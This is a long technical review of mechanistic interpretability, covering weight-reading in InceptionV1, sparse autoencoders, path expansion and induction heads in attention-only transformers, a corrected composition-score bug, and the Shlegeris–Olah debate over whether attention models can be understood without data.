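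Factoring the weights into a few components, as the group did for the frequency detectors, captures some of this collective effect but has drawbacks. A simple factorisation of a boundary detector's inputs puts both directions of frequency change into one component, so the component is itself polysemantic. The components also no longer line up with the ReLUs, which act on neurons one at a time. And since each neuron gets its own set of components, it is hard to combine the results into a picture of the whole network. *Visualizing Weights* also raises the hope that networks trained to have few nonzero weights would have no tail to worry about, but calls it speculative to apply conclusions from such networks to ordinary ones.

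Large weights can mislead too. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision transformers, labels some concepts "spurious" because they have high weights but are rarely active together with the concepts they connect to.

### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons make the tail more worrying, and InceptionV1 seems to create some of them from cleaner ones. For example, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in mixed4c, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs instead of having its own clean detector. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

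If someone reads those weights with the usual labels, the car neuron excites a neuron labelled "dog", so cars look like evidence for dogs. A later neuron that uses the car feature may receive a little of it from each of the dog neurons. The connection that matters for cars would then be spread across weights that look unimportant.

When two neurons have five meanings each, 25 connections share a single weight. Suppose that weight is 0.3. Training may have needed only the pairing of car fronts with wheels, and the other 24 may be side effects that other weights cancel or that rarely matter because the inputs don't co-occur. The weight alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. More careful labelling doesn't help, since even a perfect list of all ten meanings doesn't show which pairings the network uses. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each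 had a single meaning, or to train networks without the problem.

### What sparse autoencoders found

Sparse autoencoders attempt unfolding on a network's activations, not on the network itself. Gorton trained them on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The autoencoders filled gaps among the curve detectors, split the double-curve neuron and separated the meanings of other neurons. The original group had tried and failed to categorise one neuron in conv2d1, which the autoencoder divided into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, for colour contrast and for more complex striped patterns. A boundary detector in mixed3b with a preference for fur on one side became two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. The old label for that neuron was roughly right, but it combined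 two things that the network may use separately.

Gorton at first trained on only the branch of mixed3b with 5 by 5 convolutions, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it. Later experiments on the whole layer contradicted this. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which gives the original reading some support, but a grid of weights into one curve neuron still leaves out any part of the feature represented in other branches.

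Later work supported the families of rotated features more than the individual features in them. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a related model on each image together with its rotations and reflections, 32 versions in all. The model's features fell into clusters that largely matched the families the original group had catalogued by hand.

The weights between features can be hard to interpret even when the features themselves are better. An autoencoder feature is a direction across many neurons, and each neuron applies its own ReLU before its output reaches the autoencoder. The effective weight $n_1Wn_2^T$ between two features skips all of these ReLUs, so its terms can cancel, as they can in expanded weights that skip the ReLUs in a bottleneck.

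### Later tests of the image circuits

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons had hindered the original group. The paper mentions the effective-weight formula, then describes another way to trace a circuit, in which the researcher ablates the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the feature it most resembles. One resulting circuit runs from features for animals facing left and right, through a feature for animal faces, to features for white fur and dogs' legs. This circuit makes sense and resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020, but Bozoukov offers it only as an example and doesn't report whether the weights between those features agree with it.

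Other researchers have gone back to altering the neurons. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a channel that responds to several concepts with several channels that each respond to one. *DUNE* (2026) similarly divides a neuron's incoming weights among new subunits. If an input clearly belongs to some of the concepts, the subunits for those concepts receive its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. The pieces always add up to the original weight. This is close to the unfolding that Olah and colleagues hoped for, although researchers must first use data to find which concepts the neuron responds to.

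The weight-editing test has made less progress. In 2020, Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the curve or boundary circuits in 2025 or 2026, and Fel and colleagues did not ablate anything or change any weights in their study of curves. Anyone running the test today would first have to decide what to edit. Changing one weight into a curve neuron affects every feature that uses the neuron, while changing a feature's input means adjusting many weights across several branches. The two edits should therefore have different side effects.

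## Reading weights in transformers that have only attention

Reading InceptionV1 was hard partly because its features don't line up neatly with its neurons. A transformer's residual stream has no neurons at all. Someone could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's outputs, so a single coordinate of the stream, or a single weight attached to it, means nothing on its own. Elhage and colleagues, in a project that Olah led at the AI company Anthropic, got around this by multiplying weight matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both corresponded to tokens. Tokens such as "Israel" can be understood without feature visualisation.

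A nonlinear function between two matrices would prevent them from being multiplied together, so the group studied small transformers without MLP layers. Most had 12 attention heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, and a residual stream of 768 numbers. The group also left out biases. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, and the group folded most of this step into the neighbouring weights.

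### What an attention head computes

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. A head multiplies it by a value matrix $W_V$. At position $i$, it then averages the resulting vectors in the proportions $A_{ij}$ of its attention pattern, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream. Altogether, the head adds

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j.$$

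The two matrices always appear together, so Elhage and colleagues treat their product, $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$, as a single matrix. This matrix determines what the head writes at position $i$ if it attends to position $j$, but not where the head attends. It has 768 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64, so a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream.

The attention pattern depends on two other matrices. One produces a query, $W_Qx_i$, at the current position, and the other produces a key, $W_Kx_j$, at each position the head can see. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

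$$s_{ij} = (W_Qx_i)^T(W_Kx_j) = x_i^T\,W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^TW_K.$$

This is a bilinear form, which means that the score is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so that the proportions add up to one.

Heads in the same layer work independently. Standard code stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but this gives the same answer as computing each head's output separately and adding them up.

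Every component adds to the same stream, so a later component reads a sum that includes whatever an earlier one wrote. If the earlier component writes with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and the later one reads with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ describes the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. They resemble the expanded weights of InceptionV1, but the multiplication ignores only the rescaling, because the residual stream has no ReLU. Virtual weights cover only the direct connection, though, and a component in between may read the same information and pass on something different.

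### From tokens to tokens

The simplest transformer has no layers, only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, so the product $W_UW_E$ describes the model completely. This product is a table with an entry for every pair of current and next tokens. Since the model can't use earlier tokens, the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

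Adding one attention layer gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term is the direct path, which again contributes only bigram statistics. Each head adds a path that runs from an earlier token through the embedding, the head and the unembedding to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion. It is ordinary algebra that turns a product of layers into a sum of paths, and it doesn't change what the model computes.

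The attention patterns are the only nonlinear part of this formula. Suppose a researcher runs the model once, records every $A^h_{ij}$, and runs it again with those values held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the model adds up table entries in fixed proportions. The same is true of attention-only models with more layers. However, while the tables come from the weights, the proportions depend on the input, so another text would give another linear function.

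Each head has two tables. The expanded QK table, $W_E^TW_{QK}W_E$, gives the score between any current token and any earlier token. The expanded OV table, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, shows how much attending to any earlier token changes the logit of any possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries.

Large entries in both tables together make a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, the current token and a predicted next token, with any amount of text between the first two. Without running the model on a sentence about Israel, the group found the skip-trigram "Israel", later "K", and then "nes". The last two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Researchers dispute whether skip-trigrams are enough to describe a one-layer model, because earlier tokens compete for a head's attention.

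### A bug that the weights predict

A head can't store each skip-trigram separately, because one matrix determines where it attends and another determines what it writes. For an earlier token $a$, a current token $b$ and a next token $c$, the strength of the skip-trigram has roughly the form $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "keep" when the current token is "in", and 0.5 when it is "at". Suppose also that attending fully to "keep" adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". (All four numbers are invented.)

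| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The head is useful for "in mind" and "at bay", but it also promotes "in bay" and "at mind", and no choice of these four numbers could avoid that while keeping both useful effects. The group often saw such bugs in the expanded weights. Someone testing the model on ordinary sentences might never notice them. But the direct path or another head may cancel the error, so a single head's tables show a tendency that may not lead to a mistake in the model's output.

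Nobody can read 2.5 billion entries, so the group also looked for ways to summarise a table. Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means that attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. Eigenvalues offer a rough test for copying. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. In an expanded OV table, a positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large excess of positive ones suggests copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were significantly copying, which matched what the group saw when they inspected the tables. The test isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some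 tokens lower their own logits.

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. No hidden algorithm remains, but there is far too much for anyone to keep in mind. Individual weights can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

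### How two heads make an induction head

With two layers, path expansion produces a third kind of term:

$$\text{Id}\otimes W_UW_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h}\otimes W_UW^{h}_{OV}W_E \;+\; \sum_{h_1,h_2} A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes W_UW^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}W_E.$$

In each term, the matrix before the symbol $\otimes$ moves information between positions, and the matrix after it acts on the vector at each position. The identity matrix, Id, moves nothing. With 12 heads per layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through one head in each layer.

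*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines three ways a second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output. In Q-, K- and V-composition, the later head's query, key and value matrices, respectively, read from a part of the residual stream that the earlier head affects. V-composition produces the 144 two-head paths, each of which behaves like an extra attention head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, so their effects are hidden in the second layer's attention patterns.

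K-composition allows a second-layer head to act as what Elhage and colleagues named an induction head. Suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. At the position of "Dursley", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about "Mrs" into the residual stream. The second-layer head computes its key at that position from the copied information, so the key represents "Mrs" and not "Dursley". The query at the second "Mrs" also represents "Mrs", so it matches the key and the head attends to "Dursley". The head's OV matrix then raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token. A single layer can't do this because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens being compared, not on the token before the one attended to.

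To find out from the weights which heads compose, the group measured the size of a matrix product. For K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\,W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\;\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product is zero if the later head's keys ignore everything the earlier head writes, and large if they depend strongly on it. For Q-composition, $W^{h_2}_{QK}$ is transposed, and for V-composition $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ takes its place. The group subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shapes. In the two-layer model they studied, only K-composition stood out, and only between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which mostly attends to the previous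 token.

They then tested the mechanism on the weights. If it is right, the matrix that compares queries with the copied information should favour identical tokens, and the OV matrix should copy. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did in all the induction heads. The group considered whether this was circular, since they had picked these heads for their high K-composition. But K-composition is measured by a norm, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so picking heads this way didn't guarantee positive ones.

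Even here, they also ran the model. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still found the token that had followed the earlier copy, although such text looks nothing like the training data. Another experiment checked the decision to ignore the 144 two-head paths. Each had a small V-composition score, but together they might matter, much like the long tail of small weights in InceptionV1. The group recorded all the attention patterns, then reran the model several times with the patterns frozen, while limiting how many heads a path could pass through. Allowing two-head paths reduced the loss only slightly. (The loss is the model's average prediction error.)

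### The error in the norms

The published composition scores turned out to be wrong. To save time, the group's software rearranged the order of the matrices in a long product. Moving the last matrix to the front leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

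Then $PQ$ is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while $QP$ equals $P$, with norm 1.

Olah explained in a correction to the article by Elhage and colleagues that the software had measured to what extent an induction head's queries came from the same part of the residual stream that the previous-token head copied into. Induction heads should score highly on this measure, while other kinds of composition mostly vanish under it, so the diagram made the model look simpler than it was. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Before publishing the correction, Olah had said that the bug led the group to misunderstand the induction heads in this model, which they had chosen because it seemed the simplest case available.

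The error affected only that diagram, so the eigenvalue results still hold. Running the model on repeated random tokens would not have revealed the mistake, because that experiment showed where the induction heads attended, not which earlier heads supplied their keys.

In a replication, Adam Scherlis's group at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, trained other two-layer attention-only models and replaced the heads' computed attention with idealised rules to estimate how much the simple account leaves out. When the previous-token head attended exactly to the previous token, the model recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference that ablating the head would cause. A simple matching rule for the induction head recovered only about 65 per cent. Extending that rule to also match the last two tokens added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the difference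 unexplained.

The score has weaknesses even when the software computes it correctly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few directions with large weights can dominate it, and that it changes when researchers rescale the weights to simplify them. They repeated the two-layer experiment on a publicly available attention-only model. Its strongest induction head should compose with two previous-token heads, but the score was high for only one of the pairs. Their alternative ignores the size of the weights and measures how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads from. It identified both pairs and few others.

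The choice of measure matters more in larger models. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, the two measures ranked pairs of heads similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, which a researcher would look at first, the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because it connects heads that earlier experiments on particular sentences had linked, so they judge the reading of the weights by evidence that depends on data.

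### Induction heads in larger models

Most transformers have MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters and can't be multiplied through in this way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) nevertheless proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

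They explained that analysing weights and eigenvalues is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and its output must raise that token's logit. In small attention-only models, scores based on this behaviour correlated well with measurements of the weights. This makes the definition more credible, but they couldn't repeat the check in large models, where they needed it most.

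The definition can also cover heads that work differently. The group saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, whose residual stream contains information about position. An early head finds a previous copy of the current token and copies its position. A later head shifts that position forward by one in its query and attends there. This circuit produces the same behaviour through Q-composition instead of K-composition, so a researcher can't tell from the behaviour alone which circuit to expect in the weights.

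Most of the evidence came from training and running 34 models, with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss used to measure it rose from under 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. However, the largest models had only about 15 saved snapshots each, so the timing was coarse, and another ability could have developed at the same time. For example, the models might have learned to compose heads in general, with induction heads as only one result.

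To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The change supplies what the previous-token head normally provides, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment is clever because it used the mechanism found in the weights to choose what to change.

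The group also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Their main ablations removed a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but kept its contribution to those heads' attention patterns. A previous-token head that affects the output only through the keys of induction heads would therefore appear to do little, even though the circuit fails without it. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken a lot of compute.

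### How strong the group thought its evidence was

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLP layers, and large models. They also distinguished the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning from the claim that these heads contribute most of it.

They rated the coincidence in training as medium, correlational evidence for both claims in every group of models. They rated the altered architecture as medium evidence in small models and weak evidence in large ones. Ablation was strong, causal evidence for both claims in attention-only models. In small models with MLP layers, it was strong evidence for the claim about some in-context learning but only medium evidence for the claim about most of it. The second rating was lower because part of the learning in these models might come from interactions between heads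 and MLP layers. They did not rate ablation for large models.

In a 13-billion-parameter model, heads that met the behavioural definition also helped to translate between English, French and German, or to match abstract patterns. One of these heads directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. The group concluded only that it was plausible for induction heads to have a broad role. They also argued by analogy that the same mechanism probably operates in both small and large models, because the measurements changed smoothly with size.

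The group rated mechanistic evidence, which includes the reading of weights, as strong support for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, both with and without MLP layers, and as medium support in large models. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, they rated it weak even in attention-only models and gave no rating for the other models. At the time, they couldn't reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers at all.

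Together, the arguments in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" give strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning in small models, both attention-only models and those with MLP layers. For large models, the evidence is of medium strength, and is correlational and mechanistic. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational in large models.

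MLP layers explain much of this decline, but researchers had also begun to ask different questions. The weights of an induction head can show that it will copy what followed an earlier token, but not how often real text contains something useful to copy, or how much the rest of the model could do without the head. Answering those questions would have required running the model on real text even if every weight had been readable.

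Later experiments narrowed the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent the task a prompt demonstrates. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to complete another. Removing induction heads at first seemed to harm accuracy. But in models above 1 billion parameters, when they spared the heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads did little more damage than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

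This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, because Olsson and colleagues deliberately measured the difference in loss, not few-shot accuracy. On that older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but found none that changed in the opposite direction. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanism could change while the score stayed the same, so their case was stronger for the moment when in-context learning first appeared than for the end of training.

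## Why attention patterns depend on the whole input

The tables that Elhage and colleagues read from one-layer models give a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns these scores into shares of a fixed total, and the head weights the information from each position by its share. Each share therefore depends on every other position the head can see. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, but still described the models as collections of skip-trigrams, in a form where "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". That description led to a dispute about how well anyone can understand a model without knowing what text it runs on.

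### From scores to shares

If $s_{ij}$ is the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the share of attention that goes to $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}.$$

In a one-layer model, the weights therefore fix the ratio between any two tokens' shares of attention, but the size of each share depends on the rest of the text.

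Suppose a head gives "keep" a score of 2 and each of three other tokens a score of 0 when the current token is "in". Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, "keep" gets 7.4 / (7.4 + 3), or 0.71 of the attention. With thirty other tokens instead of three, it gets 0.20. If we instead add one token with a score of 5 to the original four, the share of "keep" falls below 0.05. Its share changes even though the table's entry for "in" and "keep" is 2 in all three cases.

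Softmax also makes entries in different rows hard to compare. Adding the same number to every score in the row for "in" changes none of the shares, because the numerator and the denominator are multiplied by the same factor. A score of 2 in that row may therefore mean something quite different from a score of 2 in the row for "at". Elhage and colleagues noted this problem and saw no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

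### Shlegeris's counterexample

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research showed that a one-layer attention-only model cannot always be rewritten as a sum of separate contributions, one for each earlier token paired with the current one. He had at first read the skip-trigram description as a mathematical claim that it could. His counterexample was a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model is given the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. No single earlier letter helps, because T and F are equally common after each of A, B, C and D.

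His model solves the task with two heads. Only their attention from Q matters, since that is where the model predicts the last letter.

| Letter attended to | Head 1 score | Head 1 output | Head 2 score | Head 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | Nothing | 100,000 | Nothing |
| B | 100,000 | Nothing | −100,000 | Nothing |
| C | 0 | Raises T | 0 | Raises F |
| D | 0 | Raises F | 0 | Raises T |
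| Q | −100,000 | Nothing | −100,000 | Nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 has scores of −100,000, 0 and −100,000. The exponentials of the first and last are zero for all practical purposes, so the head puts all its attention on C and raises T. Head 2 has scores of 100,000, 0 and −100,000, so it puts all its attention on A and writes nothing. The other strings work the same way:

| Text | Head 1 shares | Head 1 raises | Head 2 shares | Head 2 raises | Prediction |
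|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0, 1, 0 | T | 1, 0, 0 | Nothing | T |
| ADQ | 0, 1, 0 | F | 1, 0, 0 | Nothing | F |
| BCQ | 1, 0, 0 | Nothing | 0, 1, 0 | F | F |
| BDQ | 1, 0, 0 | Nothing | 0, 1, 0 | T | T |

The scores are so large only to keep the arithmetic simple. With 10 in place of 100,000, the favoured letter would still get more than 99.9 per cent of the attention. Head 1 has the same score for C in ACQ and BCQ, but it attends fully to C in the first string and not at all in the second. In BCQ the attention goes to B instead, and because B contributes nothing, the head has no effect.

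To see that no sum of skip-trigrams can do this, let $m$ be the logit of T minus the logit of F. In such a sum,

$$m(x_1,x_2) = c + f(x_1) + g(x_2),$$

where $c$ collects everything that depends on Q alone, and $f$ and $g$ can be any functions of the first and second letters. To predict all four strings, $m$ has to be positive for AC and BD and negative for AD and BC. But

$$m(A,C)+m(B,D) = 2c+f(A)+f(B)+g(C)+g(D) = m(A,D)+m(B,C).$$

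The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. A sum of skip-trigrams can therefore get at most three of the four strings right. Shlegeris made the same argument by noting that logistic regression can't learn "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Longer patterns, which pair the current token with two earlier ones, would handle this language. But he argued that for patterns of any fixed length, one-layer attention-only models can compute something that a sum of such patterns can't, because softmax involves all the scores at once.

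Shlegeris concluded that nobody can understand even a one-layer model from its weights without the data distribution, meaning which texts the model processes and how often. In his view, a parameter is understandable only if someone can tell its role without learning more about the other parameters or the data. Head 1's score of 0 for C is not understandable in this sense. He also imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles, but in Python code attends to Python keywords and writes nothing. Someone who read only its noun entries would expect it to suggest nouns in code too. He thought researchers should accept this dependence on data and build their methods around it.

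The four strings show decisively that the entries don't have separate, additive effects. They support the conclusion about data less strongly, because anyone with both tables and the softmax formula could compute the model's output on any string without having seen any strings. The data distribution matters for deciding which competitions for attention to care about. If B never appeared in the same text as C, head 1's huge score for B would not affect what the head does with C.

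### Olah's reply

Olah welcomed the example. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He did not think the example made skip-trigrams the wrong way to understand a one-layer model, and compared them to proteins. Each protein has some affinity for binding to others, but one with a higher affinity can block it. It is still correct to say that the blocked protein has an affinity, as long as people remember that what binds depends on what else is present.

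He then contrasted two ways of describing such a system. A global account lists the affinities and adds the rule that a protein with a much higher affinity blocks the others. An account tied to a distribution lists which proteins block which others in practice. Readers of the global account must consider more possibilities, but they can use it to predict what will happen in unusual circumstances.

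Shlegeris's model illustrates the advantage of having the full list of scores. A researcher who tested the model only on ACQ and ADQ would find that head 1 reads the second letter and head 2 does nothing, which is correct for both strings. They would then expect T on BCQ, but the model predicts F. The full list includes the score for B, so a researcher who used it would get BCQ right without testing that string.

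Olah worries more about explanations that hold only on a narrow distribution than about global explanations with gaps, because he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied, and because he once produced a narrow explanation himself. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. When he went back to the full training distribution, every component he thought he understood was also doing other things, and those were often its main function. He described the investigation as very casual and suspected that superposition was the cause, but his explanation had still been misleading as well as incomplete.

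Olah and Shlegeris both accept that positions compete, and both want researchers to run models on data. Olah compared this to having traces of a program while reverse-engineering it. He also agreed that a skip-trigram such as "keep … in bay" can be called a bug only relative to a distribution or a task, because it has the same standing in the weights as "keep … in mind". He suggested that a global account could be "bound" to a distribution, much as one can derive which chemicals will block which from all their affinities and a list of which ones occur together.

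Shlegeris and Olah disagree about what an explanation should be. Shlegeris doubts that researchers will ever understand models without reference to their inputs, while Olah wants an account of the mechanism that doesn't depend on inputs and can then be applied to particular ones. One participant in the exchange objected that the standard account of induction heads itself describes what those heads do on one kind of text. Olah moderately disagreed, saying that most induction heads seem to do mainly induction. He based this on an informal look at many random pieces of text, so even his defence of a global account relied on data, though from a broad distribution.

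Olah is right that a global account of attention patterns exists for one-layer models. But a person can barely use it, because each current token has a row of about 50,000 scores, one for each token it could attend to, and any pair of tokens may appear in the same text. The obvious way to shorten the list is to find out which tokens tend to occur together. Deeper models have no such list, because the vectors that a later head compares depend on how earlier layers processed the rest of the text.

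### Competition in trained models

A hand-built model can't show how much competition matters in trained models. Some participants in a Redwood programme looked into this, and Shlegeris reported that skip-trigrams and bigrams described a one-layer model "somewhat but not excellently".

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, made a more systematic attempt on GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output, then tried to predict when its features would be active. Their rules were skip-trigrams that paired a feature at an earlier token with one at the current token. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although features in later layers were harder to describe. The test compared each feature's strongest activations with cases where it was inactive, so it left out the borderline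 cases where competition might matter most.

The rules often failed because of what Friedman and colleagues call distractors. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address, when "com" follows an earlier "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Distractors affected more than a quarter of the features, even in the first layer. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. However, attending to these distractors also lowers the activation directly, which a sum of skip-trigrams could represent. The drop therefore combines this direct effect with the loss of attention to other words, whereas in Shlegeris's example B only draws attention away and writes nothing.

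They also compared choosing the rules by the size of the weights alone with choosing them by gradients measured on a small amount of text. With the same number of rules, the gradient method caught more of the cases where a feature was active but gave more false alarms.

Training can produce schemes much like the one Shlegeris designed. In a later toy experiment, a one-layer model with two heads had to predict a token from an unordered pair of earlier ones. Each head learned a ranking of the possible tokens and attended to the highest-ranked one present. One head ranked 2 first, then 3, 4 and 1, while the other used the reverse order. The first head attended to 4 only when the text contained neither 2 nor 3, so its output for 4 left out the answers that required either of them. The OV table alone shows which answers 4 promotes, but the ranking in the QK table is needed to explain why.

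In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a similarly small model on a name-completion task. After a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Adhikari reduced each sentence to two names, then one of them again, then a marker, always in that order, after which the model must produce the other name. With six possible names, there are 60 sequences, and the model trained on all of them. A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent, but with two heads it solved the task perfectly.

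Skip-grams can do this task if they take position into account. The repeated name is always in the third slot, so a sum can solve the task by adding 1 to the logit of each name in the first two slots and subtracting 1 from the logit of the name in the third. The missing name ends up with 1, and every other name with 0. Adhikari presents the task as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument on the grounds that skip-grams can't do it, but Shlegeris's proof allowed for contributions that depend on position. Perfect accuracy on this template therefore doesn't show that the model needs competition. When Adhikari removed the positional embeddings, which rules out this sum, accuracy dropped to about 70 per cent.

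The constant ratio between shares also helps to check Adhikari's account of the circuit. According to that account, the second head attends to the repeated name in the third slot and to whichever of the first two names is different. But in a one-layer model, the third name can't change the ratio between the head's attention to the first name and to the second. For any two names in a given order, the head must therefore favour the same one whichever name comes third. A switch from favouring one position to favouring the other can only appear in an average over many names.

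### Position and the first token

A table of token pairs also leaves out where the tokens are. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector $p$ to each token embedding $e$, so in the first layer, ignoring biases and normalisation, the score has four parts:

$$s_{ij} = e_i^TW_{QK}e_j + e_i^TW_{QK}p_j + p_i^TW_{QK}e_j + p_i^TW_{QK}p_j.$$

The token table includes only the part of the attention score that depends on the two tokens alone. The part that depends only on their positions can make a head attend to the previous position whatever word is there, and Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads in their one-layer models. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so each distance between two tokens has its own table of scores.

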